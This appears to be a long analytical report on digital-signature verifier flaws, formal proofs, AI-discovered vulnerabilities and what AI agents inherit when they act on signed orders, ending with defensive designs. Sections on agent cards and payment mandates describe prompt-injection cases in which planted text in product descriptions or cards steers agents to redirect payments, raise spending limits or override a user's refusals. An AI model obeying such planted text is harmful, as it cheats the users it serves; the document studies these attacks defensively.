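The main limit is the number of paths. Thirty yes-or-no tests in a row can create 2^30 paths, or about a billion, so testers have to limit the tool to a small piece of code or fix some of the input. Hash functions and arithmetic on very large numbers also produce conditions that the tools can't solve in practice. For RSA, a tester can avoid this problem by starting after the exponentiation, when the program already has the block, but the tool then can't find flaws in the code that was skipped.

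### What a proof covers

A formal proof covers every possible input, not just those someone has tested. The programmer writes a specification, which states in logic what a correct result is, and a computer checks a proof that the program always meets it.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a function that finds the smallest number in a list. The specification requires the function to return a position in the list where the number is no larger than any other, but doesn't prescribe how to search for it. The programmer writes an ordinary loop and adds hints about what is true after each step, and a tool called Verus confirms that the loop gives a correct position for any non-empty list.

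ARMOR was the first substantial attempt to do this for certificate chains. Debnath and colleagues wrote most of it in Agda, a language for both programs and proofs, and based the specification on a large part of RFC 5280. They proved that:

- the parser accepts a string of bytes if and only if it fits the specified format;
- no string of bytes can represent two different certificates, and no two strings can represent the same one;
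- the program that builds chains produces every chain that meets the specification and no others;
- each of the checks on dates, permissions and other fields passes exactly when the certificate or chain has the required property.

The proofs leave out the Python program that connects these parts and the code that converts names to a standard form. ARMOR also doesn't check whether a certificate has been revoked or whether it matches the website's address.

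A proof can't show that the specification is right, so Debnath and colleagues also ran ARMOR against 11 ordinary libraries on certificates drawn at random from a pool of 4 million. It agreed with most of them at least 99.48% of the time. In nearly all of the other cases, about 10,000 certificates, ARMOR either followed RFC 5280 more strictly or supported a part of it that the other library lacked. But it wrongly rejected five certificates because the specification it had been proved to meet contained an inaccuracy.

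ARMOR was also slow, and its makers recommend it only where correctness matters more than speed. According to Lin and colleagues, earlier such work ran roughly 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary libraries. They wrote their validator, Verdict, in Rust, a language for fast programs. In tests on more than ten million certificates from public logs, it was about as fast as the code in Chrome, Firefox and OpenSSL, and gave matching results when set to follow the same rules.

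In simplified form, Verdict's specification calls a signer's certificate valid if and only if there is a sequence of certificates in which:

1. the first is the signer's certificate and the last is one of the trusted roots;
2. any others come from the certificates that arrived with it;
3. each one's signature verifies with the key in the next, and their names match;
4. no certificate appears twice;
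5. the whole sequence satisfies the user's policy, a set of rules on matters such as dates and permissions.

These lines rule out several of the flaws in earlier sections. The first line rules out the forged certificates that Botan and Windows treated as trusted roots, because neither certificate was in the trusted set. Verdict's parser never gives two different byte strings the same meaning, so a certificate that differs from the real root in any byte counts as a different certificate. The third line rules out the wolfSSL flaw in which the library skipped the last signature.

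wolfSSL's empty-digest flaw is closer to the edge of what the proof covers. Verdict leaves the signature arithmetic to separate libraries, and a small piece of unproved code passes the data to them. A mistake in choosing the hash function could be in that code. Lin and colleagues suggest using arithmetic libraries that have proofs of their own, but the connecting code still needs careful review.

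Users also have to trust the specification, Verus and the Rust compiler, and they have to install the right roots. Their choice of policy also matters. Lin and colleagues wrote policies that imitate Chrome, Firefox and OpenSSL, and proved that these meet some of the requirements in the standards, but real browsers deliberately break others. For example, Firefox accepts a website certificate whose key usage field permits it to sign other certificates, because rejecting such certificates would block some sites. A proof that Verdict follows the Firefox policy therefore proves that Verdict accepts these certificates too.

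An agency that receives court orders could use this flexibility to write a much stricter policy for a single judiciary. However, Secure Foundations, the group behind Verdict, still calls it "a very experimental tool" in its documentation. Docs.rs' *verdict 0.1.0* adds that the proofs cover the library but not its command-line program, so an agency that runs that program depends on unproved code again.

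Researchers are extending the approach to other formats. For example, *VUPER* (2026) describes a verified parser for a more compact way of encoding ASN.1 data. None of these proofs covers the program that calls the verified code.

### Flaws that AI models find

A language model can read source code, notice that a check is missing and write a test to confirm it. It doesn't need a specification or a second library, so it can examine code that the other methods seldom reach, such as wolfSSL's optional ECCSI functions. But a model may report flaws that aren't real, and if it reports none, that doesn't prove the code is free of them.

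The largest published set of results comes from Anthropic (2026), which uses its Claude models to search open-source software of all kinds. By 2 November 2026 it reported these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to developers | 5,087 |
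| Known to be patched | 629 |

The 94.2% applies only to the one-sixth of candidates that the firms reviewed. Anthropic gives priority to serious flaws, so the reviewed group may not be typical. Confirmed findings can also include flaws that someone had already reported or that the developers don't intend to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to developers without an outside check. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though it lags behind.

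All these figures come from the company that sells the models, and critics dispute what they prove. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), a blog post on Anthropic's earlier totals from that spring, noted that people had checked only about 8% of 23,019 findings and that Anthropic had shown only 75 fixes. Both numbers have risen since. The post compares the fixes with all the findings. Comparing them with the flaws reported to developers is fairer, because developers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. They are known to have fixed about one in eight of those reported.

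The post also argues that cheaper models, including ones that anyone can download, found some of the same flaws. This is partly convincing, but a flaw is easier to find again than to find first, because whoever sets up the test can direct the model to the right code. Snyk Labs' *How Cooked Are We?* tried Claude Opus 4.7 on four projects with known login flaws. With a general prompt, it found one of the four, for about $1 to $1.50 a run. Snyk Labs warns that this was a small exploration, not a benchmark, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

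Signature flaws are a small part of Anthropic's results. Its list of public CVE records had 95 entries on 2 November. Seven are in the two categories for faulty certificate checks and unverified authenticity. Five of those concern signatures or certificates: three in wolfSSL, one in Botan and one in Mastodon, all described in earlier sections. The other two concern checksums on encrypted data. Most of the remaining entries are memory errors. One of these is in OpenSSL's function for checking signed PKCS#7 messages, but the fault is not in how the function decides whether a signature is valid.

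The evidence for these five doesn't depend on the disputed totals, because the developers of the affected software accepted the reports and released fixes. But the list can't show how common such flaws are. Of the 230 CVE records Anthropic has obtained, it had published fewer than half by then.

Other researchers have used Claude to look specifically for signature flaws. Cyber Security News' *Claude AI Finds SAML Security Flaws That Can Let Attackers Take Over* describes a project at Oblique Security that tested SAML software. The researcher gave Claude Opus a description of what an attacker could do, but no list of known bugs. The system first looked for unusual behaviour in how each program read XML. In a separate stage, the model tried to turn these findings into a working attack, which filters out harmless oddities.

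Four projects failed completely: authentik, OneUptime, the PHP library LightSAML and the Java library saml-client. Three of the attacks were forms of signature wrapping, and the authentik flaw let a comment cut short a signed username.

Cyber Security News doesn't name the researcher. authentik credits the report of its flaw to four accounts, @XlabAITeam, @vcth4nh, @ericchiang and @LHeiakim, without giving their employers. One of them may belong to the Oblique researcher, but neither source says so. authentik also doesn't say whether the four worked together or several people found the flaw independently within a short time.

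### From report to repair

Repairs can be quick once a flaw is reported. Botan's developer released a corrected version ten days after Anthropic's report, and wolfSSL repaired its empty-digest flaw in 13 days. But ruby-saml's maintainer needed about four months to repair the flaw with two parsers. *Advisories*, from Hacktron, a company whose researchers work with AI, lists a flaw that let products from the software company WSO2 accept login tokens using algorithms outside the permitted set. Hacktron reported it on 7 May 2026, and the public CVE record appeared 91 days later.

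Maintainers sometimes do not respond to reports of a flaw. Cybernews' *Critical Authlib authentication bypass flaw leaves countless apps in danger* reports that the Python library Authlib accepted messages with an empty list of signatures, because the function treated the signatures as valid unless one of them failed. CERT/CC, which coordinates such reports, could not reach the maintainers, and more than five weeks after the first report it had no confirmed fix to recommend. Python users had downloaded the library 103.3 million times in the previous month. Many of those downloads come from automated systems, so the number of affected programs is smaller, but still likely to be large.

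A fast repair can also be incomplete. authentik repaired its SAML code three times in 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-40165* (2026), published in May, describes a flaw in which a comment cut short the signed username. authentik's *CVE-2026-47201* covers signature wrapping, which the developers fixed in version 2026.2.4 and the corresponding releases. On 18 August, MITRE's *CVE-2026-57580* (2026) disclosed the flaw that Cyber Security News reported, in which a comment again cut short the signed username, so the first repair had evidently left some of the cause in place. Even an administrator who installed each update promptly was exposed until version 2026.2.6.

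How long a flaw goes undiscovered matters as much as how quickly it is repaired. Botan's flaw was in a single release, so only users who had recently upgraded were at risk. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) lists wolfSSL's empty-digest flaw as affecting every version from 3.12.0, released in 2017, until the repair in 5.9.1. Products built over nearly nine years may therefore contain the flaw, if their makers enabled the algorithms that expose it.

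### Systems that never receive the patch

wolfSSL is small enough to run in routers, cars and industrial machines, where a repair has to pass through several hands. The manufacturer must notice the new version, build it into the device's software, test the result and publish an update, and the owner must then install it. Manufacturers often stop issuing updates while their devices are still in use, and an owner usually can't tell which version of a library a device contains.

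A device may also use the flawed verifier to check its own updates, in which case a forger could pass off his own software as an update from the manufacturer. Even a sound update check gives limited protection. Issue *#343* of the security newsletter tl;dr sec describes how Chaz Schlarp used Claude Opus 5 to examine five of his own devices in about 13 hours of machine work. Only a desk light had any real protection, a signature on its software. The light checked this signature only during updates and left its memory open to anyone on the same wireless network, so Schlarp could change the software without triggering the check.

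Ordinary servers can stay unrepaired too, even after a patch is released. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that nearly 22,000 Microsoft Exchange mail servers still lacked the patch for a critical flaw that let attackers bypass the login. Administrators have many fixes to install, and Microsoft's monthly update for August 2026 alone fixed 398 flaws, the second-highest number on record.

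Repairs are slower still when the mistake is in many separate calling programs. In June 2023, researchers disclosed that some applications using Microsoft's login service identified users by unverified email addresses. Each supplier had to correct its own application. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft nOAuth Flaw Still Exposes SaaS Apps Two Years After Discovery* (2025) gives an estimate by the security company Semperis that at least 15,000 applications were still vulnerable two years later. Semperis assumed that 10% of about 150,000 applications had the flaw, so the figure is rough.

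### Whether cheaper discovery helps defenders or forgers

Defenders and forgers can search the same open-source code, and often find the same flaws. Two people independently noticed that ruby-saml used two parsers, and GitHub calls such overlap "not uncommon" when several researchers look at the same code. If cheap models can find these flaws, as flyingpenguin argues, a developer who receives a report should assume that someone else may soon find the same flaw. By Anthropic's figures, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch.

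Defenders have a clear advantage because they can search for flaws before release. A developer who had run such a search on Botan 3.11.0 a few weeks earlier could have removed the flaw before any user was exposed to it. Repairing a shared library also protects every program that installs the new version, so a forger has to find a target that still runs the old one.

Forgers gain from the delay that follows, because a patch reveals what was wrong. Demonstrations of the 2020 Windows flaw appeared within hours of Microsoft's repair. AI models now make it faster to turn a flaw into an attack. Another issue of tl;dr sec covers a flaw in WordPress, the website software, that a researcher found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and that attackers later used. The newsletter's author, who works at OpenAI, says a person often needs two to five times as long to understand such an attack as the model needed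 to find and build it. Developers have to understand the attack before they can repair the cause, and the history of authentik and ruby-saml suggests what happens when they repair only the symptom.

Easier discovery of flaws therefore probably favours defenders over several years when a library has active developers and users who update automatically. It favours forgers when a library is abandoned or a device is never updated, because the flaws remain and become easier to find. An agency that checks court orders can gain the defenders' advantage by choosing a library whose developers respond to flaw reports and by installing repairs within days.

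Besides patching faster, developers can remove whole classes of flaws. Help Net Security describes a review by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that argues for doing this instead of fixing flaws one at a time. Some signature software already does. A verifier that builds the expected RSA block and compares it with the received one leaves no unchecked bytes for an attacker to exploit, however easy it becomes to search for flaws. Verdict's proofs rule out mistakes in building certificate chains, within the limits of its specification.

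## What an AI system inherits when it acts on valid signatures

The claim that an AI system inherits the flaws of its verifier has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI system carries out orders from legitimate institutions.
2. It treats an order as coming from an institution if the order has that institution's valid signature.
3. It treats a signature as valid if the verifier reports that it is.
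4. Therefore, anyone who can cause a false acceptance can get the AI system to carry out an order of his own.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The weak points are the two uses of "if", because each makes a single test sufficient. If the agency also telephones the court before every release, premise 2 is no longer true of it, and a false acceptance alone doesn't open the file.

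What the forger can do also depends on the flaw and on the institution he imitates. The empty-digest flaw in wolfSSL let him forge any certificate, while the Node-SAML flaw only let him delete letters from a username. A forger who poses as the court can get the AI system to do only what it would do for the court.

### Proposals for AI that obeys the law

Some legal scholars want AI systems to behave roughly as premise 1 describes. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed a general duty for AI agents to obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the proposal as requiring an agent to refuse an illegal action even when it would serve the person the agent works for. The proposal builds on the law of agency, which holds human agents to the law so that their employers can't profit by having someone else break it. *Superintelligence and Law*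 (2026) describes "legal alignment" as an emerging field concerned with whether AI agents should obey the law, and why.

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, points out that even dictators need other people, because armies require personnel and governments rely on civil servants. Those people can refuse orders, but a leader with capable enough AI systems might not need them. This is a reason to build AI systems that answer to law and institutions instead of to whoever controls them.

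These proposals concern which orders an AI system should follow or refuse. Recognising a genuine order is a separate problem, and a duty to obey the law doesn't solve it. A court order can make it lawful to release a sealed file, but a forged order with identical wording does not. A law-following agent therefore can't judge whether the release is legal without knowing who signed the order.

Even a perfect verifier would not remove the danger of coups. According to the report, the plotters would probably be heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI projects. Some of them could obtain genuine signatures. If the verifier has a flaw, outsiders could also get their orders accepted.

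### Agent cards

AI agents already use signatures to decide which other agents to deal with. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs, lets an agent in one organisation find an agent in another and give it work. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its name, skills, web address and login requirements. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide for agent developers, warns that anyone who can alter a card can redirect a client's requests to another host or remove a login requirement.

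A signature would reveal the change, but the protocol makes signing optional. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an unsigned card still conformed to the specification in November 2026, and the specification only recommends that clients check any signature they find. A client that checks only the signatures it finds will accept an altered card if the forger has deleted the signature. One of the SAML products tested in 2012 had the same weakness.

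Another difficulty is that the signature itself determines where the client gets the key. As the Agentic AI Foundation describes the check, the client puts the card into canonical form, fetches the key that the signature names from a key set that the signature points to, and verifies the signature with that key. A forger can publish his own key set and point to it. The forged signature then passes the check, just as a forged root certificate did when Windows checked it with the forger's own parameters.

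*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 weaknesses in A2A, including a gap in the trust model for signing keys. The researchers counted only weaknesses that remain when every party follows the specification and turns on all its optional protections. A language model proposed 15 candidates, and the researchers kept 11 after their own review, so the list depends partly on their judgment. To address another of the weaknesses, they suggest having third parties vouch for an agent's skills and requiring each client to take those third parties' keys from the client's own settings, never from an address in the agent's card. The same rule makes sense for the keys used to check the card's own signature.

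Agent cards use JSON Web Signature, the format used for signed JSON Web Tokens. A client that checks cards with a token library therefore inherits that library's flaws. In several recent cases, such flaws included accepting the wrong algorithm.

An agent can correctly verify who published a card and still have no basis for deciding whether that organisation may give it orders. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that A2A leaves the legal relationship between the two organisations outside the protocol.

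### Payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from Google, is closer to the court-order example because an agent spends money on the authority of a signed document. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification, defines a Checkout Mandate for what the user is buying and a linked Payment Mandate for the payment. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe how these work when the user is away. In simplified form:

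1. The user approves "open" mandates that set limits, such as a maximum price, and contain the agent's public key. The user's key, or that of a trusted provider, signs them.
2. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
3. The agent writes "closed" mandates for this purchase and signs them with its own key. Each contains a digest of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can use it for a different one.
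4. The merchant and the company that provides the payment credentials check the signatures, the digests and the user's limits.

Google's sample code implements step 4 incorrectly. In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) examined the Python version, which loads its trusted roots from a file. If the file is missing, the program continues with an empty list. It should then reject every mandate, but it checks the certificate chain only when the list has entries, so a mandate signed with any self-made certificate passes.

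The same code also issued payment credentials to anyone who presented a valid mandate, without checking that the caller was the authorised payment processor. The Go version handled both cases correctly, so these are mistakes in one program and not in the protocol.

Louck found these flaws by reading the code and reported them in a single-author preprint. Google's reward programme for flaws in open-source software declined the AP2 reports. The flaws have probably had little practical effect so far, since Aviv and colleagues found no public AP2 deployment and had to build their own test system. But developers often start from sample code, and it is easy to leave out a configuration file by accident.

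### Twenty clerks and twenty copies

As an illustration, suppose a forged order passes through 20 clerks, each with a 5% chance of questioning it and so stopping it. If the clerks decide independently, the chance that at least one of them stops the order is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

If the clerks are replaced with 20 identical copies of an AI system that always respond alike, either all of them question the order or none does. The chance that none does is 95%, the same as with a single copy, so the other 19 add no protection.

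Real systems fall between these extremes. Copies of a system agree most closely when verifying signatures, because the verifier returns the same result whenever it checks the same file with the same settings. A language model's output varies more because the software picks words partly at random, but the variation can be small.

In Louck's experiments, copies of the same model usually responded alike to the same attack. He planted text in the description of a payment service, telling the AI agent to send the user's payment to an attacker's account, and ran 180 trials on each of eight models. Three models followed the instruction in 99% to 100% of trials, and three never did. Only GPT-4o (68%) and Llama 3.3 70B (10%) fell in between. For six of the eight models, the result of one trial was enough to predict nearly all the others. This agreement between copies is more useful than the percentages,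 which are weak evidence about current models because the trials covered three wordings of one attack and several of the models date from 2024.

Identical copies also let a forger test his order before sending it. He can download the agency's open-source library, perhaps rent the same model, and revise the order until it passes. If he tested forgeries on the clerks, one of them might report him.

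*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws made for people may be inadequate for actions that are harmless when a person takes them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. Forged orders raise a similar problem. A deceived clerk releases one file, but if a thousand agencies use the same AI system, a forger can send a thousand orders before anyone notices the first.

Organisations can share a point of failure without sharing software. Merchants that use x402, a protocol for online payments, rely on outside companies called facilitators to check payments. Four Pillars' *Centralized responsibility is all x402 needs*, which discusses a paper accepted for the USENIX Security 2026 conference, notes that a flaw in one facilitator can therefore affect many services.

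Uniformity does help the agency, because one patch repairs every copy that receives it, whereas the agency has to teach each clerk about forged orders separately, and some will forget.

### The model as a further reader

Several XML flaws arose because the verifier and the calling program got different content from the same file. A language model also interprets the file, but it has no fixed rule for what belongs to the order. An ordinary program takes the file number and the recipient's name from set places, while a model processes whatever text the tool supplies, which may include the covering email, the filename and any comments along with the signed order.

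Suppose the court issues a genuine order to release file 4471 to Ms Lee. Someone forwards it to the agency with a covering note saying Mr Black has taken over the case and should receive the file instead. The verifier reports that the order is valid. The tool gives the model the order, the note and the words "signature valid", without showing that those words apply only to the order. If the model treats the note as part of the signed order, Mr Black gets the file, even though the verifier made no mistake.

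Signatures don't prevent prompt injection (text planted to steer a model), because the planted text can be inside the signed part. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Two reviewers judged 27 of them suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card's marketing text included an instruction to make the card's own product the top recommendation for certain tasks. A valid signature would have confirmed who published the card but would not have stopped the instruction from reaching the model. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) had already recommended signing the cards and, as a separate measure, cleaning their text before a model reads it.

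Planted text can also take effect before anyone signs. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) explains that AP2's mandates are supposed to keep items, prices and merchants consistent with what the user approved. Aviv and colleagues showed on their test system how a purchase can meet this condition and still cheat the user. The user asked for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant's catalogue included a claim that such a purchase might need authorisation for up to $80, and the merchant's price tool returned a range of $50 to $80 without the payee's name.

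A recent software update had loosened the rule that part of the agent used to compare mandates with the user's request. The agent therefore drew up a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no limit on who could receive the money. The approval screen presented the extra $30 as headroom, the user agreed, and the merchant charged $80 in a transaction whose signatures were all valid.

*Poisoned Mandates*, a poster by Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera for the hacker conference DEF CON 34, reports a cruder version of the attack. The researchers planted text in a single product description and ran it through AP2's reference implementation. The agent presented the wrong product and overrode a user who had refused seven times. The text also got past eight checkpoints that involved a human.

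A court that used an AI system to draft its orders would face the same danger. If a lawyer's submission contained planted text that altered the draft, and the judge signed it without noticing the change, the signature would be valid and the agency's verifier would accept the order.

### Checking code that an AI system writes

An AI system that can write programs might write part of the signature check itself, such as when an order arrives in a format that its usual tool doesn't support. The agency then depends on code that nobody has reviewed. Even if the system uses a sound library, it can misread the result or turn off a check, as programmers at Amazon and PayPal did by accident.

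Human programmers often make mistakes with cryptography. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) cites an earlier study of 11,748 Android apps in which 88% misused at least one cryptographic function. The 2026 paper found that AI-written Rust code contains the same kinds of mistake and a new kind, calls to functions that don't exist.

A missing check is more dangerous than an invented function, because Rust won't compile a call to an invented function but will compile a program that lacks a check. *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (2024), which examined code written by ChatGPT, gives the example of a program that accepts any server name, as Apache HttpClient 3.1 did.

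Researchers still test for this mistake in newer models. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) used 12 Java security tasks, each worded three ways, and collected 23,760 programs, some from GPT-5.5. Its list of misuses includes improper checks of certificates and server names.

If each copy of an AI system wrote its own checking code, the copies would at least make different mistakes. That helps when every copy has to accept an order, but not when a forger can send the order to each copy in turn, because he needs only one to accept it.

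### People rely on the same libraries

One objection is that none of this is specific to AI. A clerk who opens a signed PDF also depends on a verifier, and the studies of PDF viewers and email programs examined ways to deceive people.

The objection is correct about premise 3. A program with no AI that released files automatically would inherit the same flaws. An AI system differs in how much of the office it replaces. In a human office, the verifier's result goes to people who may know the clerk of the court, remember why a judge sealed file 9032, or mention an odd order to a colleague. They can't check a signature by hand, but they have information that the forger didn't supply.

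Conventional software could replace such people only for routine decisions that programmers could spell out in advance. AI systems can take over decisions that used to need a person's judgment, so more orders will face no obstacle except the verifier's result. The inheritance argument is about automation, and AI matters to it because it greatly extends what an office can automate.

### Stolen keys and deceived officials

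Another objection is that a forger has easier options than finding a flaw in a library. The record so far supports this. The forged warrant that Verizon accepted in 2023 involved no cryptography, and even for the 2020 Windows flaw, the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities names no victim.

Aviv and colleagues' study of AP2 also supports it. They assumed that nobody could forge a signature and that all software followed the protocol's cryptographic rules, but they still identified 48 threats and rated eight of them high risk in at least one type of system. The threats include stolen signing keys, keys that were weak from the start, and a key issued for one role being accepted as a key for another.

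Stolen keys and deceived officials are therefore probably the more common danger, but a library flaw can do more damage. A thief with the clerk's private key can sign only as that office, and the judiciary can revoke the certificate once it learns of the theft. A forger who exploits a flaw like wolfSSL's can sign as any office below a suitable root. Because no key was stolen, the court has no reason to raise an alarm. Revoking the clerk's certificate wouldn't stop the forger, since he can create a new one.

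The assumption that software follows the rules is also open to doubt, since the missing-file flaw in AP2's own sample code breaks it.

### Whether the model can spot a forged order

Perhaps the AI system doesn't need to trust the signature alone, because it can judge whether an order makes sense. Some evidence supports this objection to premise 2. In Louck's trials, three models never followed the planted payment instruction, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified it as an attempt at prompt injection.

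Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured this ability by asking nine models to judge agent cards. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 real cards that the reviewers had labelled suspicious or malicious, and 14 of the 282 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28, but also 45.7% of the harmless cards. When the researchers inserted attacks into harmless cards, the best model detected 97.0% of them and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the unaltered cards. On cards written entirely for the test, detection rates ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across models.

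Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when forgeries are rare. Suppose the agency receives 2,000 orders a year, two of them forged, and its model does as well as GPT-5.5 did on the real cards. It will flag about 100 genuine orders and probably both forgeries, so staff will investigate about 50 genuine orders for each forged one.

Court orders are also likely to be harder to judge than agent cards. A bad card usually contains something odd, such as a boast or an instruction. A forged order can copy a genuine one word for word and change only the name and the file number. Real courts also sometimes issue orders that look strange to an outsider. A forger can even use the order's text to ask the judging model for a favourable verdict, which is one of the ten kinds of attack in the study.

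A plausibility check helps against careless forgeries, and it makes forgery harder if it uses facts the forger can't see, such as whether file 4471 relates to Ms Lee's case. It is weak against a forger who knows the case and has a genuine order to copy.

### The cost of refusing signed orders

The remaining objection is that an AI system that distrusts valid signatures also does harm. Suppose the agency has mistakenly published a file containing a witness's address, and the court orders it to seal the file by evening. If the system refuses because the order looks unusual, the witness remains in danger. A system that often overrode courts on its own judgment would also take over a power that belongs to judges, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to obey the law.

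This objection leaves intact the claim that the system inherits the verifier's flaws, but it rules out the simplest response, which is to trust signatures less across the board. How much proof the agency should demand depends on which mistake it can undo. A delayed release is usually easier to put right than a wrongful one, but for the witness's file, delay is the harder mistake to undo. The agency can reopen a file that it sealed on a forged order, but if it delays a genuine order and a stranger reads the witness's address, it can't reverse the disclosure.

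## Designing the check so that one flaw is not enough

As described so far, the agency's AI system releases a file whenever one verifier accepts one order. A better design requires a forger to get past several checks that don't share weaknesses. Each check still has gaps, and most also delay or refuse some genuine orders.

### A narrow format and a list of keys

Suppose the agency and the judiciary agree that every release order is a plain text file of six lines: the order number, the action, the file number, the recipient, the issuing office and an expiry date. The clerk's office signs the exact bytes of this file and sends the signature separately. Before any verifier runs, a short program rejects files that are too long, contain characters outside an agreed set, or have a missing, repeated or extra line.

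The verifier is set to accept only one signature algorithm and one hash function. The agency's list of permitted signers includes a public key for each office, which the agency obtained directly from the judiciary. The verifier uses the key and curve parameters on this list and ignores any that arrive with the order. It still checks whether the judiciary has revoked the office's certificate.

These rules would have stopped many of the flaws in earlier sections, but not all:

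| Problem | Do the rules stop it? |
|---|---|
| Rearranged XML or an updated PDF | Yes, because the signature covers every byte of a plain text file |
| A token that names its own algorithm | Yes, because the settings fix the algorithm |
| A forged certificate for the clerk's office | Yes, because the forger's key is not on the list |
| A lawyer's order signed with his own valid certificate | Yes, because the lawyer is not on the list |
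| Java's signature made of zeros | No, because the order itself has the right format |
| A calling program that reads an error as success | No |
| A stolen court key | No |

A check designed this way refuses more orders. A recipient's name may include a letter outside the agreed set, or a judge may want to add a condition that has no line in the format. Staff have to handle these orders by hand. When an office changes its key, the verifier rejects that office's orders until someone updates the list.

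Nobody seems to have published figures on how many forgeries such rules stop in practice. The argument for them is that most past flaws depended on a choice that this format doesn't offer.

### Separating the verifier from the AI system

The verifier should run as a separate service that has no access to the personnel files. The AI system passes it the unmodified order and receives the verified text, the signer's identity and the full status, including the reason for any INDETERMINATE result. The system uses only verified bytes, so a covering note never reaches the model as part of the order.

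The AI system should not be able to change the verifier's settings or use a check it wrote itself. The records database should also require approval that comes directly from the verifier and covers a specific file and recipient. Then, if planted text causes the model to request file 9032 when the order names file 4471, the database will reject the request.

Separation also limits the damage from memory errors, which make up most of the flaws on Anthropic's public list. An attacker who takes over the verifier can't read the files directly, but can still make it approve forged orders. Separation doesn't stop ordinary false acceptances either.

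Many companies already route encrypted web traffic through a separate verifier, an inspection device that checks each website's certificate for the computers behind it. CISA's *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* warns that those computers then cannot validate the connection to the website themselves. The agency can avoid this problem by keeping every original order and signature so that another verifier can check them.

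### Two verifiers that must both accept

Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one forged order in 1,000 and wrongly rejects 1% of genuine ones. The agency adds a second verifier with the same error rates and releases a file only if both accept the order. If their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other, the chance that both accept a forged order is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

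Requiring both verifiers to accept an order increases false rejections, because either one can stop a genuine order. If each independently rejects 1% of genuine orders, the chance that at least one rejects a given order is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. An agency with 2,000 genuine orders a year would have about 40 stopped instead of 20.

A third verifier gives the agency the option of a majority vote:

| Arrangement, with independent errors | Forgeries accepted | Genuine orders rejected |
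|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Two, and both must accept | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.99% |
| Three, and any two must accept | About 3 in 1,000,000 | About 0.03% |

For releases, the agency should require every verifier to accept, because under majority voting two verifiers with the same flaw can outvote a correct one. Staff should look at any disagreement. The verifiers should also return the same text and the same signer, since two programs can both report "valid" after reading different content.

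Disagreements are useful as warnings. The test certificate that Botan accepted and OpenSSL rejected would have alerted an agency that ran both.

Transport engineers have used paired programs for decades. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish State Railways switched signals in the Gothenburg area to red when two programs disagreed. Both systems could stop safely. The agency can too when it handles releases, since it can keep the file closed while it asks the court.

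### The 1986 experiment

The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the failures are independent. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) uses the same calculation for two programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses, and warns that claims of independent failure are rarely, if ever, correct.

The best-known evidence comes from Knight and Leveson, the two American computer scientists who also described the aircraft and railway systems. Their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities separately wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200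 random tests before entering the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was correct more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127 inputs. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

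One pair shows how little a second program can add. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, we would expect them to share about 0.3 failures (323 × 936 / 1,000,000). Version 20 failed on all 323 inputs that version 8 failed on.

The general formula explains the difference:

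chance that both fail = chance that A fails × chance that B fails when A has failed

The probability that both verifiers accept a forgery is the probability that A accepts it, multiplied by the probability that B accepts a forgery that A has accepted. If the verifiers fail independently, the second probability is B's ordinary failure rate. For versions 8 and 20, the second probability was 1. If A accepts one forgery in 1,000 and B accepts half of those, the pair accepts one in 2,000, which is only twice as good as A alone.

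Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounded numbers. More than one overlooked a way for three points to lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

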